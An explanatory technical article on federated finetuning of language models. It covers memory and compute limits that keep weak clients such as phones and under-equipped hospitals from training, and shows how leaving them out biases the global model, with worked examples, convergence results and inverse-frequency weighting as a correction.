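# Weak Clients in Federated Finetuning of Language Models: How Leaving Them Out Skews the Global Model, and How to Include Them

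## Federated finetuning and its clients

Federated finetuning lets several organisations or devices adapt one language model together while each keeps its data to itself. A central server holds the shared model, called the global model. The participants, called clients, train copies of it on their own text and send the server the resulting changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the general technique, federated learning, for mobile phones. Researchers have since applied it in hospitals, banks and other organisations that hold sensitive records.

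A group of hospitals may want one model that picks out diagnoses, drugs and test results from their clinical notes, but privacy rules make it hard for them to pool the notes. Boutros (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, treats medical records as a classic example of this difficulty, because even when there are many patients, their records are spread across separate health systems. Each hospital could train alone, but its model would then suit its own documents better than those of other hospitals. Barlow, Chicklore and colleagues (2025), in *Open LLM-based actionable incidental finding extraction from [18F]fluorodeoxyglucose PET-CT radiology reports*, finetuned a language model on 1,999 scan reports from one London centre to flag unexpected findings that need follow-up. Its F1 score, which combines missed findings and false alarms into one number where 1 is perfect,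 was 0.917 on new reports from the same centre and 0.79 on reports from another London hospital.

Sites get better models by training together than by training alone. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, treated collections of clinical notes from different institutions as separate sites and adapted models of eight billion parameters across them. One task was to recognise which terms in a note belong together. When two sites took part and the models were tested on one site's notes, models trained at a single site averaged an F1 of 0.648 and the federated model scored 0.860. On the easier task of spotting the terms, federated training scored 0.850, almost as high as the 0.856 from pooling all the notes in one place.

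Training, however, takes graphics processors (GPUs) that few hospitals own. The university hospital Saint-Luc in Brussels paid $400,000 for a server with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, enough to run a large assistant for its physicians and to finetune small and medium-sized models. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, consider that price out of reach for most hospitals. Barlow and colleagues restricted themselves to a single consumer card, an RTX 3090, but write that most UK hospitals are unlikely to have even that. So a federation of ten hospitals might well have only two or three that can train the model, while the rest have notes to learn from but no way to train on them.

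### One round of training

The standard algorithm is federated averaging (FedAvg), also from McMahan and colleagues. In each round, the server sends the current global model to the participating clients. Each client trains its copy on its own data for a number of steps and returns the result. The server then averages the returned models, parameter by parameter, to produce the global model for the next round. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, describe the usual synchronous form, in which the server waits for all participants before moving on, so one slow client delays all the others.

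Averaging the parameters of neural networks does not obviously give a useful model. McMahan and colleagues tried it on two small networks that recognise handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random values, but when they had started from the same values, it did better on the full training set than either network. FedAvg provides this shared starting point because all clients begin each round from the same global model.

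The goal of the whole procedure is a set of parameters, written θ, that works well for the clients on average. Wang, Gounley and Hanson (2026), in *Resource-Adaptive Federated Text Generation with Differential Privacy*, state it for N clients as the minimisation of

f(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ fᵢ(θ)

where fᵢ(θ) is the loss of client i, a measure of how badly a model with parameters θ predicts that client's text. Every client is in this sum, whether or not it is able to train.

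McMahan and colleagues use a variant that weights each client by the size of its data:

f(θ) = Σᵢ (nᵢ/n) fᵢ(θ)

Here nᵢ is the number of examples on client i and n is the total. If one hospital has 30,000 notes and two others have 5,000 each, the first formula gives each hospital a third of the weight, so a note at a small hospital counts six times as much as a note at the large one. The second formula counts all notes equally, which gives the large hospital 75 per cent of the weight. Which formula is fairer depends on whether the federation exists to serve its member institutions equally or their patients equally.

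If each client takes one small step downhill on its own loss, using all its data, then averaging the resulting models with the weights from the objective f gives exactly one step downhill on f. FedAvg lets clients take many steps between averages because sending models back and forth is slow. In the experiments of McMahan and colleagues, this cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. But the average then only approximates a downhill step on f, because each copy drifts some way towards parameters that suit its own client. The average also matches f only if every client in the sum sends back its model.

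### What a client has to compute

Language models gain their general abilities in pretraining, where they learn to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in enormous bodies of text. Few organisations can afford this. *A Survey on Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters, which took 21 days to pretrain on 2,048 GPUs. Finetuning continues training the pretrained model on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a particular purpose, such as clinical notes with the diagnoses marked. Full finetuning can change every parameter.

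Both stages rely on backpropagation. The client first runs a piece of text forward through the model's layers and compares the prediction with the correct answer to compute the loss. It then works backwards from the last layer to the first, using the chain rule of calculus to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. Together, these values form the gradient, which the optimiser uses to adjust the parameters to lower the loss. The backward pass needs the activations, which are the layers' intermediate outputs from the forward pass, so the client has to keep them in memory or recompute them. This is a large part of why training demands so much more of a machine than running the model does.

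Hardly anyone in federated finetuning updates all the parameters. The usual choice is low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed for finetuning in general. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices of weights. LoRA leaves such a matrix W₀ frozen and adds a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A. For an input x the layer then computes

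h = W₀x + BAx

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small. Training changes only A and B. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original. After training, the client can add BA to W₀, so the finished model runs no slower than the original.

A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a size that occurs in models of about eight billion parameters, has 16,777,216 frozen entries. At rank 8, B and A have 4096 × 8 = 32,768 entries each, so the client trains 65,536 values, one for every 256 that stay fixed. Rank 8 is a realistic setting. *Flow of Knowledge* (2025), an experiment in federated finetuning for healthcare, used it on two models of eight billion parameters, with adapters on both the attention and the feed-forward matrices and only three rounds of communication.

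Hu and colleagues conjectured that so few values are enough because the change a model needs to learn a new task is much simpler than the model itself. Their tests supported this. On GPT-3, whose matrices had a full rank of up to 12,288, a rank of just one or two was enough for the tasks they tried.

LoRA suits federated finetuning because the clients and server need to exchange only A and B. Li and colleagues put the reduction in communication at 98.5 per cent compared with sending the full model. But each client must still hold the frozen matrices and run the forward and backward passes through them, so LoRA reduces communication far more than it reduces the hardware a client needs.

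### How clients differ

Data heterogeneity means that different clients' data follow different distributions. If the data are instead IID (independent and identically distributed), all clients' data come from one distribution, as if they had been pooled, shuffled and dealt out at random. Each client's loss then differs from the loss of the whole federation only by chance. With non-IID data, a client's loss can be an arbitrarily poor estimate of the federation's loss.

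Clinical text is non-IID. In the collections that Li and colleagues used, notes from MIMIC-III, a widely used research database, are much longer than the rest and mention nearly twice as many drugs as the notes in another collection, because the patients differ. The two hospitals in the study by Barlow and colleagues described the same kind of scan for the same disease, but their reports averaged about 390 tokens (words or pieces of words) at the first and 570 at the second. Findings that needed follow-up appeared in 39 per cent of reports in the first hospital's training set and 62 per cent of those at the second.

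Computational heterogeneity refers to differences in clients' memory, speed, energy and availability. In *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) imagine one site with two 32 GB V100 GPUs, another with a single 24 GB RTX 4090, and a third with a bank of A100s. If all three get the same work, the faster sites have to wait for the slower ones. Real federations have similar differences in hardware. In *CoM³eT* (2026), two German university hospitals and a research institute jointly finetuned a model for medical images. One hospital trained on a single Tesla T4, while the other used a single RTX A5000.

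A strong client can finetune the model locally within the limits on memory and time, and a weak client cannot. Whether a client is strong depends on the task. The RTX 3090 used by Barlow and colleagues could finetune a model of 14 billion parameters only because they had compressed its weights to four bits each. Time matters too, because a client that needs a week for a round that the others finish in an hour delays any server that waits for every client. The participation rate is the share of clients that can train and send updates. If M of the N clients are strong and all M take part, it is M/N.

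### Organisations and devices

The characteristics of a weak client depend on the kind of federation. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two main settings. In cross-silo federations, the clients are organisations, typically 2 to 100 of them. They are almost always online, the server can identify each by name, and each can take part in every round. Wang and colleagues assume that such a client holds thousands to tens of thousands of texts.

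Cross-device federations consist of phones and other personal devices, possibly billions, with little data on each. The server picks perhaps 50 to 5,000 devices for each round, and most devices will train at most once. A phone may be eligible only while idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. Avent and colleagues expect 5 per cent or more of the chosen devices to drop out before the round ends. The server may also stop waiting once enough results have arrived, and discard any that come later.

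Both kinds of heterogeneity occur in both settings, according to *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021), though the limits on computation are tighter for devices. A hospital has far more computing power than a phone, but it is also likely to attempt a far larger model. Kuo and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners and found that organisations interested in cross-silo federations tend to have fewer resources than the technology companies that run cross-device ones. The interviewees often raised privacy law, trust and the effort of agreeing on common standards, so a hospital may be missing from a federation for reasons that no training method can fix. A hospital counts as a weak client if it has resolved these issues and has joined or would like to join, but cannot do the computation.

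FedAvg, as McMahan and colleagues designed it, trains on a random fraction of the clients in each round for efficiency, so a client that misses one round may be in the next. A weak client without the memory to train, however, misses every round. McMahan and colleagues noted a related problem in 2016. Speakers of American and British English will tend to plug in their phones at different times, so the devices available at a given hour may not be representative of all clients. They considered this problem beyond the scope of their work.

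With language models, the concern has shifted from what time of day clients can train to whether their hardware is strong enough. Wang and colleagues start from this concern in their work on federations of organisations. If only strong clients train, the global model skews towards their data, and the skew is worst where the weak clients' data differ most from the strong clients' data.

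## Why weak clients cannot take part

A client can be weak because it is short of memory or time. The memory requirement is easier to calculate, because most of it follows from the number of parameters and the bytes each one occupies.

### A memory budget for LoRA

LLaMA2-7B, a 2023 model still commonly used as a test case in this research, has about 6.7 billion parameters in 32 layers. A client might finetune it with LoRA at rank 8.

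The frozen weights are by far the largest item, taking 25 GB at 32 bits (four bytes) per parameter, where a gigabyte is 1,024³ bytes.

The adapter needs far less memory, about 0.3 GB in total. With matrices A and B beside every attention and feed-forward matrix, the client trains about 20 million values, or 0.3 per cent of the model's parameters. These values take 0.07 GB, and their gradients take another 0.07 GB. AdamW, a common optimiser, also keeps two running averages per trained value, one of the gradient and one of its square, which add 0.15 GB.

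The memory that activations take up depends on how much text the client processes at once. In LLaMA2-7B, storing one vector of 4,096 numbers per layer takes half a megabyte per token at 32 bits. A batch of 16 texts of 512 tokens therefore needs 4 GB, and backpropagation usually needs more than one vector per layer. A client that is short of memory can use smaller batches or recompute activations, but both slow down training.

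Two measured profiles fit this budget. *Memory-Efficient Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models via Layer Pruning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the FedPruner method, reports 26.9 GB for LLaMA2-7B with LoRA. The weights made up 92.8 per cent of this, activations 7.2 per cent and the LoRA matrices 0.018 per cent. *Beyond End-to-End* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes the ChainFed method, reports 27.1 GB with an older kind of adapter, a small trainable network inserted into the model's layers. The weights took 24.71 GB, activations 1.88 GB, and the adapters and their gradients 0.50 GB. LLaMA2-13B, about twice the size, needed 50.8 GB. Largely the same group produced both profiles, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

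Both papers compare these totals with the 4 to 12 GB of memory in typical phones and similar devices. They conclude that a client can save little memory by shrinking the adapter or the activations, so it must hold fewer of the model's parameters. That conclusion depends heavily on how many bits are used to store each weight.

### What weight precision changes

The 25 GB of weights in the two profiles corresponds to four bytes per parameter, so both are for a model stored at 32 bits. Finetuning with LoRA rarely needs this much precision. Weights that change during training need fine precision because rounding would otherwise erase many of the small updates. Frozen weights receive no updates, so they only need enough precision for the layers to compute nearly the right outputs. The client can therefore compress them to 16 or even 4 bits and keep only the adapter at higher precision.

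The table shows a recalculated budget for LLaMA2-7B, using the 1.9 GB of activations from the profiles plus 0.3 GB for the adapter, its gradients and the optimiser.

| Bits per frozen weight | Frozen weights | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 25.0 GB | 2.2 GB | 27.2 GB |
| 16 | 12.5 GB | 2.2 GB | 14.7 GB |
| 4 | 3.1 GB | 2.2 GB | 5.3 GB |

At 32 bits, the client needs a data-centre card such as a 32 GB V100. At 16 bits, a single 24 GB consumer card is enough, and the 16 GB Tesla T4 at one of the German hospitals in *CoM³eT* would barely be enough, but almost all phones are still excluded. At 4 bits, the total seems to fit on a phone with 8 GB of memory.

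In practice, 4-bit finetuning needs more memory than the table suggests. For their accuracy tests, Wu and colleagues compressed the LLaMA2 models to 4 bits and simulated 20 devices, each with a random 3 to 9 GB of available memory. They trained on batches of 16 texts of up to 512 tokens. If 5.3 GB had been enough to train the 7B model, more than half of the devices should have qualified. Only 15 per cent did, and none could train the 13B model.

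Two details in the paper suggest that the real requirement is about 8 GB. If memory is spread evenly between 3 and 9 GB, 15 per cent of devices have more than 8.1 GB. A device with 3 GB could also train a reduced model with 12 of the 32 layers, which scales up to 8 GB for all 32. Some of the difference probably comes from larger batches than in the original profile and from the temporary higher-precision copies of weights that many systems make during computation.

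With 4-bit weights, a 7B model can be trained on modest graphics cards and the best-equipped phones, but not on the typical phone. They also weaken the argument that activations hardly matter, because the weights then take only about 3 GB out of 8. In the same experiments, a method that avoids storing activations raised the share of devices able to train the 7B model from 15 to 45 per cent.

Lower precision also reduces the memory that larger models need. The 14-billion-parameter model that Barlow and colleagues finetuned in London would take 26 GB at 16 bits, too much for their 24 GB card, but takes only 6.5 GB at 4 bits. A 70-billion-parameter model takes 130 GB at 16 bits and 33 GB at 4 bits, so a hospital with a single 24 GB card could not fit it on the card even at 4 bits.

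Compression can create a new difference between clients. If strong clients train their adapters on a model with 16-bit weights and weak clients train theirs on a 4-bit version, the server averages adapters that have learned to correct slightly different models. Luo and colleagues warn of a related problem, where combining gradients from sites that use different number formats can introduce silent errors and, at worst, make training diverge.

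### Why LoRA saves more communication than memory

LoRA does save memory compared with full finetuning. A client that trains every parameter with AdamW must store the weights, the gradients and two running averages per parameter. At 32 bits, each of these four sets of values takes 25 GB, for a total of 100 GB before activations. LoRA still stores all the weights but removes nearly all of the gradients and running averages, which cuts this total by about three quarters.

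The reduction in communication is far larger, because the client and server do not exchange the frozen weights in each round. The client sends 20 million values instead of 6.7 billion, about 335 times fewer. This helps clients with slow connections. According to a 2023 Cisco report cited in the survey by Wu and colleagues, about 30 per cent of edge devices, such as phones and sensors, still relied on 2G or 3G networks with less than 10 megabits per second. At 10 megabits per second, uploading the whole model at 16 bits would take three hours, while uploading the adapter takes about half a minute. The client still has to download the frozen model once, which takes three hours at 16 bits or 45 minutes at 4 bits.

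Shrinking an adapter that is already this small saves little memory. Lowering the rank from 8 to 4 saves about 0.15 GB, which is not enough to let a client that is several gigabytes short take part.

### Slow processors, heat and batteries

A client with enough memory may still take too long to train. The forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. With LoRA, the backward pass takes about two more, because the client must pass gradients back through the frozen weights but doesn't have to compute gradients for the weights themselves. In the FedPruner experiments, each selected device trained for ten steps per round. If the batches were full, with 16 texts of 512 tokens each, a device processed about 82,000 tokens per round, which takes about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ operations for LLaMA2-7B.

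The dissertation *Federated Machine Learning with Resource-Constrained Devices* (Pfeiffer, 2025) gives rough speeds for common hardware. A high-end phone performs 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations per second, a low-end phone about a tenth of that, and a server GPU 10¹³ to 10¹⁴. At these speeds, the round takes a fast GPU 22 seconds and a high-end phone between 37 minutes and six hours. A low-end phone at the bottom of its range would need two and a half days, if it could hold the model in memory. These estimates are optimistic, since no device sustains its peak speed throughout training.

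Phones have particular trouble sustaining training. Many recent phones contain a processor for neural networks, but Pfeiffer notes that its reduced-precision arithmetic is suitable for running a model and generally not for training one. Training therefore often runs on the general-purpose processor, which also has to respond to the user. A phone can draw at most a few watts, compared with several hundred for a server GPU, and it has no fan. When it overheats, it lowers its clock speed, which slows training further.

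Ageing batteries have a milder effect. A worn battery may deliver only half its original peak power, but a processor's power draw grows roughly with the cube of its speed, so by Pfeiffer's estimate the phone loses only about 20 per cent of its speed. Owners may be the bigger obstacle, because they gain little from a training round that drains the battery. The survey by Wu and colleagues lists energy use among the factors that may deter clients from joining.

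### What phones manage in practice

Most studies simulate weak devices on servers, but Geng, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a testbed of real ones for *EdgeFlowerTune*. It has four Android phones (the iQOO 15, Huawei P50 Pro, Huawei Mate 20 and Huawei nova 9 Pro) and a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer with a built-in GPU. The iQOO has 16 GB of memory plus 16 GB of virtual memory, which uses storage as a slow extension. The Mate 20 has 6 GB and the others have 8 GB. A device with more memory is not always faster. The nova 9 Pro was the slowest device, behind the Mate 20, which is older and has less memory.

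The testbed has no iPhones. According to Geng and colleagues, Apple's operating system aggressively ends background processes that use a lot of memory, which made long training runs unstable. So an iPhone can be a weak client because of its software, even if its hardware could handle the training.

Geng and colleagues considered models with several billion parameters infeasible on such devices and chose three much smaller ones. The table shows what these models needed for standard LoRA finetuning with FedAvg. For the two smallest, the figures are peak memory averaged over clients, and the range covers different tasks and tests.

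| Model | Parameters | Memory on the client | Devices that could train it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-270M | 0.27 billion | 1.3–2.4 GB | all |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 3.4–4.6 GB | all |
| Gemma 3-1B | 1 billion | about 10 GB | iQOO 15 only |

These figures are high for such small models, especially as the texts were only 64 tokens long in most tasks and 128 in the other. Even at 32 bits, the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B take only about 2 GB, roughly half of the memory the clients used. Those of Gemma 3-1B would take about 4 GB out of 10. The finding that weights fill over 90 per cent of memory therefore does not hold for small models on phones. Gemma's vocabulary of about 260,000 tokens probably adds to its memory use, because the last layer computes a score for every token in the vocabulary at each position in the text. TinyLLaMA, which has 1.1 billion parameters and a much smaller vocabulary,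 needed only 5.4 GB in the measurements by Wu and colleagues.

Training was also slow. Geng and colleagues set up 100 clients, 20 for each type of device, and selected ten at random in every round. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Qwen2.5-0.5B started at 63 per cent accuracy. It took 6.7 hours to reach 71 per cent and 32 hours to reach 78 per cent. On SocialIQA, which tests common sense about social situations, accuracy took 95 hours to rise from 56 to 66 per cent.

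The SocialIQA run used 4,643 kilojoules of energy, at an average of nearly 14 watts. A phone cannot draw that much power for days, so the figure most likely covers all of the ten clients that train at the same time, each drawing little more than one watt. Divided among all 100 clients, the total is 46 kilojoules each, about two thirds of a full charge for a modern phone. An owner might accept this if the phone trains while plugged in, but it is a lot of energy for a small model and one narrow task.

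The absolute times call for some caution, because a run without disturbances took about one hour in one of the paper's tests and 158 hours in another, with the same model, method and task. Comparisons within a single test are more informative, and one shows how slow clients hold up the rest. On a set of school science questions, a federation of 100 Jetson boards finished in 20 hours, while the even mixture of boards and phones took 156 hours to reach the same accuracy.

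Adding more slow phones than the even mixture had made little difference, because slow phones already held up most of its rounds. A pool with no Jetson boards and 80 per cent of its clients on the two slowest phones took 169 hours. If 20 of 100 clients are the slowest type and the server picks ten at random, about 90 per cent of rounds include at least one of them.

### Deadlines and the choice of fast clients

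These delays give the server a reason to exclude clients that can train. The simplest rule is a deadline. A client that needs W operations at a speed of s operations per second, and then uploads u bits at b bits per second, takes

t = W/s + u/b

seconds. If t exceeds the deadline, the server averages the other results and discards the late one, and the client has used its time and energy for nothing. For the LLaMA2-7B round above, a deadline of one hour requires a sustained speed of about 6 × 10¹¹ operations per second, which only the fastest phones would reach.

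A server can also avoid slow clients before the round starts. Luo and colleagues describe two well-known systems that take speed into account. TiFL groups clients into tiers by speed, so that fast clients need not wait for slow ones. Oort favors clients that are both fast and useful for improving the model, so a slow client needs especially useful data to compete. Such rules shorten training without setting an explicit minimum, but a client that the server rarely selects has little influence on the global model.

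Some systems set minimum requirements that exclude weak clients outright. Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, learns its word suggestions through federated learning, and Pfeiffer reports that it leaves out devices with less than 2 GB available for training. He considers this acceptable for a system with so many users, but expects smaller federations to lose valuable data if they do the same. Gboard's limit also predates the finetuning of large language models on phones, for which 2 GB would barely be enough to fit the smallest model in EdgeFlowerTune.

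### Clients that are late and clients that can never train

Pfeiffer separates hard constraints, which prevent a device from training a given model, from soft constraints, which only slow training down. Memory is the usual hard constraint. Processor speed, limited power and competition from other apps are soft constraints, but they become hard when the server cannot wait for the device to finish.

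A client with too little memory for a model can sometimes still train it by recomputing activations instead of keeping them, or by moving weights between memory and storage. Both methods make training much slower, so the client may miss the deadline.

A phone that is always too slow for the deadline contributes nothing to the global model, just like a phone without enough memory. A longer deadline would let the slow phone take part, but the phone without enough memory needs a smaller model, lower-precision weights or a different training method. An asynchronous server, which accepts updates whenever they arrive, can also include slow clients, but their updates start from an older version of the global model.

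### How the barrier differs for institutions

A phone's memory cannot be expanded after purchase, and finetuning can use only what the operating system and other apps leave free. An institution has more options. It can add a graphics card, rent one if its privacy rules allow, or compress the model's weights to fit the card it has, as Barlow and colleagues did.

Institutions also face obstacles that have little to do with their hardware. Luo and colleagues point out that an optimiser built for one version of Nvidia's CUDA software may fail on an older version, and that upgrades are slow where dozens of unrelated research groups share a cluster. Firewalls often block incoming connections, so Luo and colleagues recommend that each site open the connection to the server itself. Any of these problems can keep out a site with ample GPUs, but its administrators can fix them without buying hardware.

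A hospital with no GPU may have enough memory to take part, but its training will be slow. Ordinary servers often have 64 GB or more of main memory, enough for LLaMA2-7B even at 32 bits. One pass through 10,000 notes of 500 tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 22 minutes on a fast GPU. A server that sustains 10¹² operations per second would take 37 hours. With one pass per round and three rounds, the number used in *Flow of Knowledge*, the hospital would finish in under five days. A federation of ten hospitals that updates its model a few times a year could reasonably wait that long.

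## How leaving clients out changes what the model learns

If a federation does not wait for its weak clients, the server averages only the models that arrive. Training then optimizes the average loss of the strong clients instead of the whole federation. The best models for these two objectives may be far apart or nearly identical, depending on how many clients are missing and what data they hold.

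### The gap between the two objectives

Suppose M of the N clients are strong and train in every round, while the other N − M never train. Let f_strong be the average loss of the strong clients and f_weak the average loss of the weak ones. The federation's objective is a mixture of the two:

f(θ) = (M/N) f_strong(θ) + (1 − M/N) f_weak(θ)

Subtracting f_strong(θ) from both sides gives

f(θ) − f_strong(θ) = (1 − M/N) (f_weak(θ) − f_strong(θ))

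The first factor on the right is the share of clients that are absent. The second is how much worse the same model does on the absent clients' data. The bias is large only if many clients are absent and their data differs from that of the clients that remain. If the server weights clients by data size, M/N becomes the strong clients' share of the examples. In the earlier example of one large hospital and two small ones, losing the small hospitals removes two thirds of the clients but only a quarter of the notes.

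A higher loss on the weak clients' data does not by itself mean that training went in the wrong direction. Their notes may simply be harder to predict, so that f_weak exceeds f_strong by the same amount whatever the parameters are. Both losses then have their minimum in the same place. The minimum moves only if the two losses slope differently, which the same formula expresses with gradients:

∇f(θ) − ∇f_strong(θ) = (1 − M/N) (∇f_weak(θ) − ∇f_strong(θ))

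A model with one parameter, θ, shows how large the effect can be. Each client's loss is (θ − a)²/2, where a is the value of θ that suits that client best. Two strong clients have a = 0 and eight weak clients have a = 1. The average loss over all ten clients is lowest at θ = 0.8, where it is 0.08. With only the strong clients, training ends at θ = 0. The strong clients then have no loss, but each weak client has a loss of 0.5, and the average over all ten rises to 0.40.

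In this example, leaving out the weak clients raises the average loss by w²d²/2, where w is their share of all clients and d is the distance between the two values of a. Halving either w or d cuts the increase to a quarter. If the weak clients made up 20 per cent of the federation instead of 80, leaving them out would add only 0.02 to the average loss.

The two groups conflict more in this example than clients usually do in finetuning, because a single parameter has to fit both. A language model has enough parameters to learn one hospital's abbreviations without forgetting another's. Leaving out a hospital may then mean only that the model never learns that hospital's abbreviations, and the resulting loss of accuracy has to be measured.

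### Random and resource-correlated exclusion

Clients that are missing for reasons unrelated to their data cause a milder problem. Suppose the server picks two of the ten clients at random and trains only on them. Training ends at θ = 1 if both are weak, at 0.5 if one is weak and one is strong, and at 0 if both are strong. The average over all draws is exactly 0.8, the right answer, and the expected loss is 0.116, compared with 0.40 when only the strong clients train.

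Random exclusion also becomes less harmful as the federation grows. With 1,000 clients in the same proportions, training on a random 200 adds about 0.0003 to the average loss. Training on the 200 strong clients still adds 0.32, because adding more clients of the same kind provides no information about the others. If the server draws new clients in each round, as FedAvg normally does, the errors of individual draws tend to cancel out over training.

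Data are resource-correlated if their distribution differs between strong and weak clients. Excluding weak clients then biases the model towards the strong clients' data. *Asking the Crowd the Right Question* (2026), which studies how to weight clients whose data lean in different directions, makes the same distinction. In its setting, partial participation is harmless if the server observes who takes part and participation does not depend on how a client's data lean. But the server cannot check the second condition from the data it receives, because it would need to know what the absent clients hold.

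### Clients that join less often

Many weak clients are slow or often offline but still join some rounds. Suppose both strong clients in the example train in every round, and the server picks two of the eight weak clients at random to train with them. Each weak client then trains a quarter as often as a strong one. Every average contains two models pulled towards 0 and two pulled towards 1, so training settles at 0.5.

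The server can correct this by weighting each update by the inverse of the client's participation frequency. A strong client, with frequency 1, gets weight 1, and a weak client, with frequency 1/4, gets weight 4. In each round, the two strong clients then have a total weight of 2 and the two participating weak clients have a total weight of 8. These are the same proportions as in the full federation, so the optimum returns to 0.8.

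| Who trains | θ settles at | Loss of a strong client | Loss of a weak client | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten clients | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Only the two strong clients | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Weak clients a quarter as often | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| The same, with inverse-frequency weights | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

At 0.5 both groups have the same loss, which some federations might prefer to the lowest average. But the losses are equal here only because of how often the weak clients happen to join. If they joined a tenth as often, the model would settle at 0.29.

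Inverse-frequency weights make training noisier because a few updates stand in for many missing ones. A client that joins in 2 per cent of rounds gets a weight of 50, so one unusual batch of its data can change the global model a lot. For a client that never joins, the weight would be 1/0, which is undefined, and no other weight would help because there is no update to multiply.

### Where FedAvg converges

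Several theorems establish where FedAvg ends up when some clients join more often than others, and they rely on a few recurring conditions. A loss is smooth if its gradient changes at most L times as fast as the parameters do. It is convex if it has no separate valleys in which training could get stuck, and strongly convex if it also curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount μ. Bounded heterogeneity means no client's gradient differs from the federation's by more than a fixed amount. The losses in the example satisfy all these conditions, but a language model's loss is not convex.

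Rahimi and Kalogerias (2025), in *Convergence of Agnostic Federated Averaging*, worked out what FedAvg optimises when the server knows nothing about participation and simply averages whatever arrives. Let q(A) be the probability that exactly the clients in the set A take part in a round, and |A| the number of clients in it. FedAvg then minimises Σᵢ pᵢfᵢ(θ), with weights

pᵢ = Σ q(A)/|A|, summed over all sets A that contain client i

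This is the chance of picking client i by first drawing a round's participants and then choosing one of them at random. Over T rounds, the gap to this objective's minimum shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The proof requires convex losses, bounded gradients and gradient noise, parameters confined to a bounded region, and participants drawn independently in each round from the same distribution.

The theorem still holds when some pᵢ are zero. If the weak clients never take part, their weights are zero, and FedAvg converges at the same rate to the minimum of f_strong. A training curve computed from the participants' losses would therefore look normal.

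A client's weight also depends on who else takes part. If each weak client in the example decides independently whether to join, still with probability 1/4, the number present varies from round to round. A weak client counts for less in rounds when many others join, so the optimum is about 0.45 instead of 0.5.

In their experiments, Rahimi and Kalogerias found that simple averaging beat a version that multiplied each client's model by its known pᵢ. Multiplying by pᵢ favours frequent participants a second time, and the comparison used the availability-weighted objective rather than the equal average over all clients, so the result is not evidence against inverse-frequency weights.

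Ying, Li and Yang (2025), in *Exact and Linear Convergence for Federated Learning under Arbitrary Client Participation*, measured the distance from the federation's true optimum θ*. They assume smooth, strongly convex losses, bounded heterogeneity, exact gradients, and an unknown but positive participation probability for every client. With a constant and sufficiently small learning rate η and s local steps per round, the expected squared distance in the long run is at most

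80η²κ²L²(s − 1)²(δ² + σ²) + 10κδ² + (16ηs²/μ)(δ² + σ²)

Here κ is L/μ, σ bounds the heterogeneity, and δ bounds the difference between the participation-weighted gradient and the equally weighted one. The first term comes from clients drifting apart during local training, and the last comes from differences in their data. Both contain the learning rate η, so lowering it shrinks them. The middle term, which Ying and colleagues call biased sampling, does not contain η, so changing the learning rate cannot remove it.

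In the example where weak clients join a quarter as often, the two gradients are θ − 0.5 and θ − 0.8. They differ by 0.3 at every θ, so δ² is 0.09. L and μ are both 1, which makes the middle term 0.9. The true squared distance between 0.5 and 0.8 is 0.09, a tenth of that. The bound is loose, but it correctly includes an error that remains however slowly the federation trains.

### When participation is correlated over time

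Both these theorems assume that each round draws its clients independently of other rounds, which is often untrue in real systems. Phones tend to be available at night, and some systems make a client sit out a minimum number of rounds after each participation. They do this mainly to combine federated learning with differential privacy, a guarantee that limits what the released model can reveal about any one client. *Debiasing Federated Learning with Correlated Client Participation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) models this waiting rule as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on a limited stretch of the past.

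Making clients wait after they take part evens out participation. Suppose the server picks one client per round from three with availabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. With no waiting rule, the first client does 80 per cent of the training. If clients must sit out one round after taking part, its share drops to 47 per cent. If they must sit out two, they take turns and each does a third.

Sun and colleagues proved that, unless clients participate in strict rotation, FedAvg keeps an error that grows with the squared distance between the clients' long-run participation shares and equal shares. They showed that this error is unavoidable without a correction. Their proof assumes smooth losses, bounded heterogeneity, a bounded gradient of the overall objective and positive availability for every client. It does not require convexity, so it comes closer to neural network training.

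They also proposed a correction in which each client tracks how often it has taken part and divides its local learning rate by that frequency. This removes the unavoidable term, and the proof no longer needs to assume that the overall gradient is bounded. A long waiting period reduces the bias without this correction, but it can slow training badly because the server may have to wait for the few clients still eligible.

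### Estimating how often clients join

Inverse-frequency weights are easy to calculate once training is over, but the server needs them from the first round. Wang and Ji (2023), in *A Lightweight Method for Tackling Unknown Participation Statistics in Federated Averaging*, addressed this with the FedAU algorithm. They first showed that if client i joins each round with probability pᵢ and the server multiplies its update by a fixed weight ωᵢ, FedAvg minimises an objective in which client i has weight ωᵢpᵢ. Setting ωᵢ to 1/pᵢ therefore restores the original objective. This version of FedAvg divides the sum of updates by the total number of clients, not by the number participating in that round, so a client's weight does not depend on which other clients participate.

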